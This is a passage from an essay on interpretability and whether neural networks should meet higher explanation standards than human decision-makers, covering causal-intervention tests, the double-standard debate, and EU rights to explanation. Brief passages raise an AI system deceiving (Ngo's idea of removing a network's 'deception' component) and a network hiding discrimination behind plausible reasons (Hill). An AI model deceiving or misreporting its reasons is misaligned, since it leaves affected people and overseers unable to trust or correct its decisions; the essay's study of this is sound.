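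A third suggestion was that the noise might contain a real picture of a baseball, too faint for people to see. In that case a short explanation would exist after all. The objector thought it more likely that the program had exploited a weakness in the network. Someone could check for a hidden picture by removing the noise with software and seeing whether a baseball appeared.

The objector was right to reject the list of pixels, but a worse problem than its length is that it covers only one picture. Researchers train and test networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and each photograph would need its own list. Even a short explanation is of little use if it applies to a single picture. We should judge an explanation's length against the number of cases it covers, so a long one that covered all the photographs would be worth having.

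A commenter, 1a3orn, offered a more precise definition of understanding in the discussion of the essay *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. On 1a3orn's definition, understanding a model means turning its dense causal graph, with a huge number of points and arrows, into a sparse one with a handful of labelled points. One can then predict what will happen from the sparse graph alone. The path from Dallas to Texas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku is an attempt at such a graph.

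1a3orn then argued that this test is too demanding. Nobody can reduce the weather, a rocket's exhaust or another person's brain to a sparse graph, yet people forecast the weather and board aeroplanes. They can also control some of these things by intervening earlier. Engineers cannot steer exhaust once it is burning, but they can redesign the rocket, just as developers can change a language model through its training data. 1a3orn predicted that every language model that plays chess well would have a lot of chess in its training data.

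Another commenter replied that someone who wants to know how a car performs should certainly drive it, but should also open the bonnet. The comparison with weather is also less helpful than it seems, because forecasters have no sparse graph but do know what their variables stand for, such as temperature, pressure and wind. Researchers have to work out what a network's activations stand for. People who fail the sparse-graph test may therefore know a great deal about a system, as forecasters do, or very little.

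### Can a complicated skill have a short description?

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the most impressive abilities of brains and networks have short descriptions. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. If a game lasts 800 moves and each move offers 100 reasonable options, there are 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, possible games. A rule that excluded half of them would still leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹.

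Recognising objects may be more like Go than tic-tac-toe. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object, and much of what they know about each is arbitrary. Balloons, for instance, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a complete description of what a person knows would have to list them. Lillicrap and Kording report that networks trained on ImageNet are hard to shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that nobody can make sense of the shrunken versions either.

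A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, describe a gas that contains an enormous number of atoms. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a brain may not be so easy to summarize, because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and may carry traces of events from long ago.

Lindsay answered this pessimism in an earlier review, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), which covers research on networks that check for the same small patterns all over an image. She agrees that labels such as "face detector" leave out most of what these networks do, but argues that shorter descriptions should still exist. Some training methods produce networks that work just as well with a fraction of the weights. In one study, researchers could predict up to 95% of a network's weights from the remaining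 5%.

These results show that a list of weights contains a lot of repetition, but a person might still be unable to follow what is left. For AlexNet, 5% would still be 3 million weights. Lindsay later claims, more cautiously, that it is reasonable to expect some description of a network or a brain that is shorter than a list of all its weights and activity, but she doesn't promise that people will find it satisfying.

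The disagreement may resolve differently for each skill. Lillicrap and Kording allow that some tasks, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves, are simple enough for a short model. Running to catch a ball seems to be another. A fielder needs to know very little about the world to cancel the acceleration of the ball's image, whereas a chatbot needs a vast number of unrelated facts, such as which city is the capital of Texas.

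### Explaining a system by how it learned

Even if a finished system has no short description, the process that produced it may have one. Lillicrap and Kording propose explaining both networks and brains by their architecture (how the units connect), learning rule, and objective (the measure that learning improves). For an artificial network, such a description is useful as well as short. An engineer who knows it can build a different network for a different task, but can do little with the finished weights alone except run them.

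For brains, Lillicrap and Kording take encouragement from the size of the human genome, which holds at most about 6 billion bits of information. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, or roughly 17,000 for every bit. Genes therefore cannot specify the strength of each synapse separately and must instead contain more general instructions for building a brain that learns.

Hasson and colleagues go further and call artificial networks "glass boxes", since engineers choose all three ingredients and can read every weight. On this view, networks look like black boxes only to people who insist on finding rules that a person could follow. Hasson and colleagues argue that networks and brains both learn by direct fit, which means adjusting a huge number of connections to fit a huge number of examples without discovering the principles behind them. *Parallel development of object recognition in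 newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes simulations suggesting that an animal could learn to see this way, but the simulations don't show that animals actually do.

The strongest argument for this approach is that a system's history can be used to predict its mistakes. According to Hasson and colleagues, a face-recognition network trained on Western faces but no East Asian ones will be worse at telling East Asian people apart, much as people are worse at recognising faces of a race they seldom see. This prediction doesn't require inspecting the network's weights.

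The three ingredients do not determine what a network learns. In an experiment that Hasson and colleagues describe, researchers trained the same network twice with the same images, learning rule and objective. With correct labels, it learned to label new images, but with shuffled labels, it memorised the training images and could not label new ones. The explanation therefore has to include the data, which Lillicrap and Kording say nobody can describe briefly. Lindsay hopes researchers will find a summary of the statistics of natural images that could stand in for the full set of images.

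Even the data may not be enough, as the opposite solutions of the small collision-detecting networks suggest.

### Predicting what a change will do

Lindsay argues that researchers should judge an explanation by whether it predicts the results of new experiments on the system. She ranks an analysis lowest if nobody can interpret its results, and higher if the results offer some intuition but suggest no experiment. An analysis whose results suggest a definite experiment ranks higher still, and one whose results are then confirmed by that experiment ranks highest.

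She gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits from noisy images. An analysis might separate the network's activity into patterns that represent the digit and patterns that represent the noise. If the analysis is correct, removing the noise patterns should make the network read more accurately. If accuracy does not improve, the analysis is wrong, even if it is neat.

This test is good at distinguishing causes from things that accompany them. It also requires a researcher to predict the result of an intervention, not just carry it out. Jonas and Kording intervened on every transistor, but a researcher who believed that one was specific to Donkey Kong would have to predict that disabling it would leave a fourth game working. The prediction would fail if that game needed the adder containing the transistor. An experimenter has complete access to an artificial network, so she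 cannot blame a failed prediction on missing recordings.

A copy can also pass this test, because an engineer can predict the effect of switching off a unit by switching it off in a second copy first. The test is therefore useful only with a limit on length, so that the prediction comes from an explanation rather than from running the system again. A subtler problem is that two conflicting explanations may both pass.

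### When several explanations fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. One network, with two inner layers of three units each, had learned exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The adder in the microprocessor also uses XOR to find its result digit.

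There is more than one way to compute XOR. One procedure checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if at least one is but not both. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either condition holds.

| Inputs | At least one? | Both? | Only the first? | Only the second? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | No | No | No | 0 |
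| 0, 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0 |

The procedures always produce the same output, so researchers have to look at the steps in between. Suppose a researcher claims that certain units record whether both inputs are 1. To test this, she can give the network the inputs 1 and 0, which produce the output 1, and then replace those units' activations with the ones they have for 1 and 1. If she is right, the output should change to 0. An explanation gets a perfect score if every such swap has the predicted effect.

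Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate procedures on the XOR network. Both got a perfect score, and each fitted in several different places in the network. The researchers then worked in the opposite direction, first finding a group of connected units that could do XOR alone and then interpreting what each unit did. Many groups could do XOR alone, and each had several interpretations that fitted its activity perfectly.

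Having several explanations of one event is often harmless. A fielder's wish to get the batter out and the control law he follows both explain his run, and they are compatible because they answer different questions. Méloux and colleagues ruled out this kind of variety by keeping the question and the type of explanation the same. Their explanations conflict over which steps the network takes or where in the network those steps occur.

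The XOR result shows that an explanation can pass every swap test without being the only one that does. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so a false explanation has few chances to fail, and a larger task provides many more. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, could tell the Clock from the Pizza by examining the scores that a network gave to each possible answer. So the XOR result doesn't mean that the path from Dallas to Austin is just one of many equally good explanations of Haiku.

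Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop asking for a single explanation and accept any that lets them predict and control the network. They suggest that researchers who think real understanding requires a unique explanation could instead adopt stricter criteria or ask for several kinds of evidence at once. An engineer who only wants to repair a fault can probably accept two explanations, but someone who wants to know whether a model used a particular fact cannot if only one of them includes that fact.

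### Connecting Marr's levels

The microprocessor shows the value of connecting levels of analysis. Engineers know what problem the chip solves, which steps solve it and which transistors carry out each step. They can therefore explain that Donkey Kong needs a particular transistor because it is part of a circuit that performs an operation the game uses. Someone who knew only one level could list the results of the experiment with disabled transistors but not explain them.

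Lindsay thinks most neuroscientists are looking for something close to Marr's algorithmic level. One account at that level describes how a chain of brain areas recognises objects. In the early areas, the patterns of activity produced by pictures of one object from different angles are tangled up with those produced by other objects, and later areas gradually separate them. This account suggests experiments, though it is not a precise model.

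But a brain or a trained network may have no tidy set of steps to find. People designed the microprocessor in separate parts, each with a job, and evolution and gradient descent don't have to produce systems organized that way. Hasson and colleagues compare the search for such steps in a trained network to the belief, common before Darwin, that every feature of an organism must have a purpose. Lindsay also concedes that what counts as a satisfactory account at this level is partly subjective.

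The modular addition network is a good reply to the general objection, since training produced an orderly procedure that nobody had designed. But addition is itself an orderly task, so this result gives little reason to expect an orderly procedure in a network that has learned to recognise balloons or write poems.

### Building one that works

The physicist Richard Feynman wrote on his blackboard, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." In a 2002 essay about whether a biologist could fix a radio, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik suggested a related test, that people understand a system when they can repair it. Jonas and Kording mention a stricter version, in which scientists describe part of a brain so accurately that an artificial part could replace it. These tests are attractive because a vague explanation will not pass them. A replacement has to work correctly in every situation, including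 those its designer never thought about.

But people can also build things they do not understand. The simulated microprocessor ran its games because its makers had copied every connection from photographs. Hasson and colleagues quote Feynman to support their claim that networks are transparent because engineers create them. However, engineers create the training process, which then sets the weights. The critics Hasson and colleagues are answering would say that an engineer who trains a network to recognise faces has simply added a second black box to the one in our heads.

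Lillicrap and Kording describe a version of the test that excludes copying and training. A good enough account of how a network recognises images would let a programmer write a working one without any learning. Nobody can do this for image recognition or Go, but it is easy for addition on a clock with 113 numbers, where a short program that uses the five cosine terms will get every sum right.

### The tests applied to four cases

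The table applies the five tests to an outfielder's run for a fly ball, a fruit fly's escape from a looming object, the modular addition network, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the question about Dallas.

| Test | Fielder's catch | Fly's escape | Modular addition network | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new cases | Mostly, for the direction of the run | Partly, since flies have more than one escape pathway | Yes, for every sum | Yes for similar questions, but anyone who knows the state capitals could do it |
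| Short description | Yes, though two accounts compete | Yes for the giant fibre, which combines the image's size and speed of growth | Yes, five circles and some trigonometry | Partly, since a direct link from Dallas to Austin works alongside the two steps |
| Predicting the effect of a change | Yes for changes to what he sees, no for changes to his brain | Yes for several types of neuron | Yes | Yes for the main features, such as those for Texas |
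| Connecting Marr's levels | No, because the neurons are unknown | Largely, for the best-known pathway | Yes | Only for some of the steps |
| Building a working equivalent | Only in simulation, and without a model of his brain | No complete one | Yes | No, except by copying or training |

Only the modular addition network passes every test, and its sole task is addition. The fly's escape circuit comes next. Researchers understand it better than they understand most of what happens in a language model, because they studied one behaviour for decades and could breed flies to test each idea.

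A short law describes the fielder's run, but nobody can connect it to his neurons or predict what would happen if someone altered them. Researchers can alter Haiku's internal activity and predict the result, but they have no comparable law that covers its answers in general. This difference is a serious problem for premise 4 of the double-standard argument, that the same kind of explanation is missing in both cases.

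The columns also differ in scope. The law for catching describes skilled fielders in general and was not meant to explain why one of them misjudged a particular ball, whereas the graph for Haiku describes one answer by one model. Psychologists would do much worse than the table suggests if they had to explain a single catch in the same detail, from the light entering the fielder's eye to the movement of his legs. Researchers can already predict some general behavior of language models, for example that GPT-4 will count to 30 more reliably than to 29, so they would do better if they only had to describe how models behave in general.

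## Is the human brain a fair standard for judging networks?

People compare networks with brains either to predict how hard networks will be to understand or to decide what people may demand of a network before relying on it. A comparison that is useful for prediction can still be a bad guide to what a bank owes someone it has turned down. Premise 6 of the double-standard argument, that the human brain is the right comparison class, is about what people may demand, but arguments for it often rely on predictions about how hard networks will be to understand.

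### Using brains to make forecasts

Richard Ngo, who writes about AI safety, proposed in an online forum that people should expect to understand large networks in roughly the ways they understand brains, unless they have specific reasons not to. Both systems spread their representations over very many units, and both learn. He compared this approach to forecasting an event by starting from how often such events happen and then adjusting.

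Neuroscientists linked language and memory to particular regions of the brain long before they could explain how those regions worked. Ngo suggested that researchers might do the same for networks, for instance by finding the part of a network responsible for deception and setting its weights to zero without knowing how it works. He called the idea speculative and the evidence for it mixed. Some trained networks contain clusters of units that connect mainly to one another, but many individual units respond to several unrelated things.

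Other forum members objected that the proposal had almost no content, since one could equally say that people will understand networks as they understand houses, except where there are reasons to think otherwise. They thought it more useful to list the specific similarities between brains and networks and work out what each implies. Ngo softened his wording but still believed the original claim.

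A difference in wiring shows why the list is better. Long connections in a brain are slow and use more resources, which encourages neighbouring neurons to specialise together. In many artificial networks, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, and each connection uses the same resources, so nothing encourages neighbouring units to specialise together. Someone who knew only that networks resemble brains would expect specialised regions in both, but learning about the wiring would make them less sure.

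A commenter in another discussion, who had studied the brain for years, argued that brains are easier to understand as whole systems than neural networks are. The substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain, is in the same place in everyone and does much the same job, even across species. The commenter compared a neuron to a house in San Diego with a cable to one neighbourhood of New York. Experience can move either end by a few houses, but it can't move the New York end to Washington. The visual cortex is therefore at the back of everyone's head, and people couldn't move their fear to another region to hide it from a scientist with electrodes. When engineers retrain a network from scratch, an ability may appear in a different place.

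Someone replied that an artificial network's wiring is also fixed, since training changes only the weights, yet the network can still learn very different things. Fixed wiring in the brain therefore doesn't prove that each part has a fixed function. But the commenter's point about shared anatomy still holds. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work to receive an electric current in certain regions of their brains, and researchers later found similar regions in people. Crude electrodes were enough because the regions were in much the same place in every animal.

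Later research supports reasoning from a system's specific features, such as engineers' complete access to a network or the circuits that fruit flies share. The human brain is a particularly poor basis for forecasting how well we can explain networks, because we can experiment on networks in ways that we can't experiment on people.

### The case against a double standard

The best-known defence of the double-standard argument is *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues. Among other things, the paper criticises a 2018 report by a committee of the British House of Lords. The committee considered it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It said this might mean delaying the use of neural networks.

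Zerilli and colleagues reply that nobody asks people for this kind of explanation. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance describes what a thing is made of, the design stance describes how its parts work together, and the intentional stance describes it as an agent with beliefs and desires. People justify their decisions using the intentional stance. Human decision-makers have never had to give anything like a design-level explanation, so Zerilli and colleagues see no reason to demand one from a network.

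They add that human reasons are often unreliable, since people confabulate and act on hunches they can't put into words. Even judges' reasons are far from complete. A judge who decides that a witness is lying relies partly on the witness's manner in court, and appeal courts rarely overturn such findings. They quote Luke Muehlhauser to show how little scientists know about the brain. He wrote in 2013 that swinging a bat at someone's eyes often makes that person duck, but that "we don't know very much about how the brain works".

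Zerilli and colleagues still want people to have a right to an explanation. In one of their examples, a program sets the price of a driver's car insurance. The explanation could be that her trips at night counted against her, or that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. Neither explanation describes the program's inner workings, but she can understand and act on both.

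They also think standards should depend on the stakes of a decision rather than on who or what makes it. For parole or medical screening, they want regular performance checks, whether a person or a machine decides. They think stricter rules for machines would be justified if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people.

Zerilli and colleagues therefore take a more moderate position than the reply about the fielder. On their view, a bank could not justify telling an applicant nothing. But their position depends on two further claims: that explanations from the intentional stance are available for networks, and that they are worth as much from a network as from a person. Their main critics dispute these claims or the inference they draw from them.

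### When something goes wrong

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that an intentional explanation is sometimes inadequate. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent a false reading to the automatic system that controlled the angle of the aircraft's nose. One could say that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. This may be true in a way, but the engineers needed to know that the system relied heavily on one sensor, and the explanation leaves that out.

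Human behaviour sometimes needs a design explanation too. Some people with a neurological disorder shout obscenities involuntarily, and it would be misleading to explain this by a desire to insult anyone. But Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that, in practice, scientists often can't provide a design explanation for what a person did, while engineers often can for an algorithm. Engineers also choose the algorithm's design, so they are responsible for it, whereas nobody is responsible for the design of a human brain. Zerilli and colleagues themselves say that decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at reasonable cost. If more transparency is feasible for algorithms, that principle supports holding them to a higher standard of transparency.

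Zerilli and colleagues could answer that crash investigators and passengers need different explanations. Their argument is about justifying a decision to someone it affects, and it doesn't rule out an investigator examining the machine. The example also involves a system whose rules were written by engineers, so it had a design explanation, which a trained network may lack.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument deals with trained networks directly. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures and depends on a combination of pixel values such as

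x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

No belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity. One could still tell a user that changing pixel x₂ would have changed the answer, but this would be nearly useless. Suppose the network outputs "dog" when the quantity is above 2, and that x₄ and x₅ are both 1. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.5, the quantity is 8. Raising x₂ to 1 lowers the quantity to 1, which changes the answer. If x₁ is 0.5 instead, the same change in x₂ lowers the quantity from about 0.06 to 0.008, and the answer stays the same. So the explanation, though true of the first picture, doesn't help the user predict the network's answer for the next one. On Dennett's account, describing something as having beliefs is justified only if the description predicts its behaviour.

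This argument is more convincing for pixels than for loans, because the inputs to a credit model are quantities such as income, which already mean something to the applicant. Researchers have also learned to translate some of a network's activity into concepts since Günther and Kasirzadeh's paper appeared. Where no translation exists, the paper's fallback of a design explanation would hardly help the user either, because the formula above is a design explanation. Then it seems better to ask whether anyone should use the network for the decision at all.

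### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that people who explain a decision also commit themselves to acting consistently with the reason they give. If a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with even less, colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid this, people tend to make later decisions that fit the reasons they have given, so even a reason that was false at first can become a good guide to what they will do.

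His evidence includes follow-ups to the experiments in which people defended choosing a photograph they had not chosen. When asked to choose again later, they kept picking the face they had defended. In another study, participants rated a political statement, and some then received false feedback that reversed their answer. Many accepted the reversed answer, and those who had argued for it tended to hold the changed view for at least a week.

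Suppose that a network predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and a separate program explains its predictions. The program attributes a prediction to the prisoner's age when the network actually used his ethnicity. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explanation will often seem to fit the predictions. But it doesn't affect the network, which will keep using ethnicity until a programmer notices. A parole officer who gave age as her reason would at least be under pressure to use age from then on.

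Peters also defends some human hunches. A doctor's quick judgement may come from rules she learned deliberately and no longer has to think about, so an opaque process can have a reasoned origin. He accepts that people absorb prejudices in the same way.

The prisoner who received the false reason gains nothing from the officer's later consistency, and may be misled about what to appeal against. In the experiments with false feedback, people became more consistent by adopting a view they had not held. Peters acknowledges that no study has compared how well human and machine explanations predict future decisions, and says that people don't always keep to their reasons, because their self-control lapses.

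His picture of an explaining program that has no influence on the decision also fits language models less well, because the reasons a model writes before it answers can shape the answer. But that influence normally ends with the conversation, so the same model may assess the next applicant without its earlier commitments. A bank could supply the missing consistency by checking the model's decisions against the reasons it has sent to customers, though the bank would then be keeping the promise instead of the model.

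The computer scientist Peter Norvig has proposed the arrangement that worries Peters, in which engineers train one system to decide and another to explain. He defended it by pointing out that people also decide first and explain afterwards. In *The Machines Learn But We Don't*, Peng (2017) asks why anyone would keep the original system if a more understandable one could predict its decisions almost as well. Peng also points out that there are established ways to hold people accountable for their decisions, but no general agreement on whether the seller, the developers or the people who built the model should answer for a machine's decisions.

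Zerilli and colleagues argue that we hold people accountable with threats of dismissal or prison because their motives can lead them astray, and that a machine without such motives doesn't need such threats. This may be true of the machine, but its owner still has motives. A lender may profit from a cheap model that wrongly rejects some good applicants, and an explanation is one of the few things that could help those applicants notice the error.

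### Opaque in different ways

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that networks are at least as transparent as people, but denies that this is enough. He argues that people tolerate one another's opacity because human brains are "stable, uniform across humans, and safe". In Muehlhauser's example, a man ducks when a bat comes at his eyes. Hill argues that although nobody can fully explain why the man ducks, everyone knows roughly what he will do and that it won't threaten humanity.

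Networks differ from one another in their training data, goals and design, and they change quickly. Hill mentions the fear that a powerful AI system might pursue its instructions in a catastrophic way that no person would consider, such as turning the universe into paper clips. His more ordinary example is discrimination. People discriminate in fairly predictable ways, while a network might discriminate in new and better hidden ways, and its ability to offer plausible reasons would make matters worse. Hill adds that if people were as varied and unpredictable as AI systems, nobody should entrust decisions to them either, so he is not applying a double standard.

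The research on small networks partly supports him. Networks trained on the same addition task learned different procedures, and those trained to detect collisions learned two opposite solutions. Researchers who study people don't have to worry that half of them detect an approaching ball by the opposite method from the other half.

Defenders of Zerilli and colleagues can reply that people are neither as uniform nor as safe as Hill suggests. Many human decisions have killed enormous numbers of people. They can also say that transparency is only one kind of protection against danger. Testing a system, limiting what it can do and watching its results may all reduce the danger without explaining anything. Hill's argument shows that the human level of transparency might not be enough for a network, but not that more transparency would make it safe. If an unpredictable decider raises the stakes,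 the argument also comes close to Zerilli and colleagues' own principle that standards should depend on the stakes.

### What people owe to those they judge

One can also object that accuracy and safety are not all that matters. A parole board that flipped a coin would wrong a prisoner even if the result happened to be right, because the board has a duty to consider his case. On this view, an explanation is evidence that the board considered the case, and it must cite only facts the board actually weighed.

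A person can breach this duty and cover it up with invented reasons. A network may also be unable to take a relevant fact into account at all. Suppose a loan applicant missed three payments while she was in hospital. If the credit model has an input for missed payments but none for illness, nobody has considered the fact that matters most to her, whereas she could at least tell a loan officer about it.

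The duty of consideration belongs to the bank, which can choose relevant inputs, let applicants add information, and have an employee review unusual cases. A human clerk who must follow a fixed table of points gives the applicant no more consideration than the model does. Muralidharan and Savulescu make a somewhat similar argument that something other than scrutinizing an algorithm's inner workings would better serve fairness, trust and people's ability to contest a decision. The duty is therefore a reason to demand a fair procedure for using a network, and only sometimes a reason to examine its inner workings.

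### The illusion of understanding other people

Psychologists have found a less flattering explanation of why people demand more from algorithms. In three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked participants how well they understood how a judge, a recruiter or a radiologist makes a decision, or how an algorithm makes the same decision. Half rated their understanding straight away, from 1 (none) to 7 (complete), and the other half rated it after explaining the decision process in detail. The table gives the average ratings.

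| Decision | Person, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated straight away | Person, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing job applicants from video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing a disease from a scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Having to explain the process lowered people's ratings for both deciders, but more for the human. For instance, people had claimed to understand the judge better, and most of that difference disappeared.

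Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person makes it the same way. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge a defendant's risk, and others that they find it very difficult. In the first group, having to explain the decision process lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. In the second, the drop for the judge was only 0.48. Participants' beliefs about their own ability therefore changed how well they thought they understood the judge, but had no clear effect for the algorithm. In another experiment, asking people to list the ways they differed from a radiologist reduced their illusion of understanding the radiologist.

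These experiments are good evidence for Zerilli and colleagues that some of the demand for transparency rests on a mistake. But the experiments measured only how well laypeople thought they understood judges and algorithms, so they don't establish that the two are equally hard to understand. They also didn't test whether imagining oneself in the judge's place leads to correct predictions. If Hill is right that human brains are fairly uniform, it might often do so, even when people can't explain the judge's reasoning in detail.

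### Which human acts are the right match?

Criminal law separates reflexive movements, such as ducking, from decisions that call for a justification. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, on which many US states have drawn, does not count reflexes and convulsions as voluntary acts. A man who jerks his arm up to protect his face and hits a bystander is usually not guilty of assault, and no court asks him to justify the movement.

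In Europe, the right to a fair trial generally includes a judgment that gives reasons, so that the losing side can decide whether to appeal. A judge has to say which facts and rules support the sentence. Bonezzi and colleagues' claim that judges have no obligation to explain how they make decisions can therefore be true only of the psychological process.

The table suggests some fairer matches.

| Human act | What people usually expect | Comparable use of a network |
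|---|---|---|
| Ducking | No reasons | Emergency braking in a car |
| Catching a ball | No reasons beyond the aim | Guiding a robot's arm |
| Reading a mammogram | A result that a colleague can check, and a good record | Sorting mammograms |
| Refusing a loan | The main reasons | Scoring applicants |
| Sentencing a defendant | Public reasons and a chance to appeal | Estimating the risk of reoffending |

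The reply about the fielder is partly persuasive for the first few rows. A passenger doesn't need an explanation when a car brakes. But if the car brakes needlessly and causes a crash, investigators will want to know how the system works, as they did after the crash of Flight 610. They would ask much less about a driver's reflex, partly because nobody designed it and no manufacturer can correct it in a million other drivers.

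In the last row, the comparison tends to count against the network. Bonezzi and colleagues describe the case of Eric Loomis, whose six-year sentence in 2013 depended partly on an algorithm that rated him likely to reoffend. He appealed because the company that owned the algorithm kept its workings secret, so he could not find out how it had produced his rating. Comparing the algorithm to a judge's brain would not have answered his complaint about secrecy.

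Juries are the best example on the other side. In England and the United States, jurors can convict someone of murder without giving reasons. The public accepts this partly because lawyers can challenge the evidence, several jurors must agree, and each jury disbands after its case. So people do accept serious decisions without stated reasons, but usually with other protections.

### Why a test of a person tells us more

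Examiners can let someone drive alone after watching her for less than an hour because humans share a biology and examiners already know a lot about people. She will recognise a child in a costume as a child, although the test didn't include one. A network that passed the same test might not recognise the child, because its successes may depend on features that no person would use, as with the supposed tank detector that responded to the weather.

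Engineers can partly make up for this by testing a network far more often. If a system makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent tests, its true error rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000. Nobody could test a new driver that thoroughly. But the estimate holds only if later cases resemble the test cases, and the worst surprises come from cases nobody thought to include. A long track record in real use is therefore better evidence, but each new version of a network starts with a short one.

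Another problem is that identical copies of a network make the same mistakes, so consulting several is no better than consulting one. Suppose five doctors examine the same scan, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority of them will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If a network is also wrong 10% of the time, consulting five copies leaves the error rate at 10%. The real difference is smaller, because doctors trained at the same school also share some mistakes. However, an engineer who finds a fault in the network can correct every copy at once.

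Zerilli and colleagues deny that an algorithm's wide reach justifies a special standard. A single ruling by a national supreme court also affects millions of people, and they would hold the court to a high standard too. This is a fair reply, but it means that a widely used network has to meet the standard for a supreme court, which publishes its reasons, rather than the standard for a fielder.

Mistakes that no person would make are also harder for a supervisor to catch. A senior doctor knows which scans confuse junior doctors and checks those more carefully. If a network fails on scans that look easy to her, she will check the wrong ones. This is a practical reason to look inside the network, or at least to study where it fails, even when its overall error rate is lower than a person's.

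### Animals, medicines, plants and institutions

Networks can also be compared with engineered things rather than with the human brain. In the discussion of *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, Steven Byrnes divided engineered things into two groups. He put planes, bridges and ordinary software in one, and plant varieties, most medicines and trained networks in the other. If a bridge behaves oddly, engineers can usually find out why without much difficulty, but this is often not possible for a medicine or a new kind of wheat. Byrnes thought it a little misleading to announce that nobody knows how networks work, since people don't usually say this about crops.

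Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly says that developers grow generative AI more than they build it, as one might grow a plant or a bacterial colony. They set the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that results.

Medicines show how society can manage things it does not fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation. Regulators rely heavily on trials that compare patients who take a drug with patients who don't, and they continue to watch for side effects after approving it. This approach would be a reasonable model for the mammogram network, which has one task and results that doctors can check. It suits a chatbot less well, because a trial tests a drug for particular conditions and doses, while people use a chatbot for purposes that its makers never tested.

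Others in the discussion warned against taking too much comfort from Byrnes's grouping. One pointed out that people have thousands of years of experience breeding plants, which rules out many dangers. Another said that the harm from medicines and plants has clear limits, because a drug won't hurt people who don't take it and a new crop will resist control only in the ways plants usually do. An AI system more intelligent than people might not have such limits. The original essayist added that many people feel safe around AI because they assume it belongs with ordinary software, so learning that it belongs with medicines should make them more cautious.

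Animals are in some ways a closer match to neural networks than people are. A blind person trusts a guide dog that can't give reasons. Its trainers know how they rewarded it but not how its synapses changed. People can rely on guide dogs because humans have lived with dogs for thousands of years, each guide dog has to pass tests, and its abilities are limited. The law commonly makes owners pay for at least some of the harm their animals do, without requiring the animals to explain their behavior. That is a useful model for accountability, but networks can be used to make decisions that animals don't make, such as who gets a mortgage.

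For decisions of that kind, institutions are the better comparison. A bank is also too complicated for any one person to understand fully, and its decisions may pass through several departments, but people still expect it to keep records, apply its rules consistently, give reasons and correct mistakes. Peng compares AI to a multinational company that avoids tax by having many homes and no home at all. This comparison identifies a problem that doesn't arise when one person makes a decision, which is that several companies may share responsibility for a network's output.

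### The right to an explanation in European law

European Union law already gives people a legal right to some explanations. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the court held that the company responsible for such an assessment must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand how it used her data. Providing the algorithm or a list of every step in the calculation is not enough.

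The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It is consistent with Zerilli and colleagues' view that an applicant doesn't need to know the inner workings. But the words "actually applied" appear to rule out plausible explanations invented afterwards, which people often give one another.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to explanation that is specific to AI. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education and law enforcement. The right excludes the critical infrastructure systems on that list. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the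 system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

Dziennik.pl's *Algorytm odmówił pracy, kredytu lub świadczenia?* (2026), a Polish guide for people refused a job, a loan or a benefit by an algorithm, explains that applicants do not automatically get the source code or trade secrets. It also explains that an organisation can't satisfy Article 86 by saying only that it used a statistical model.

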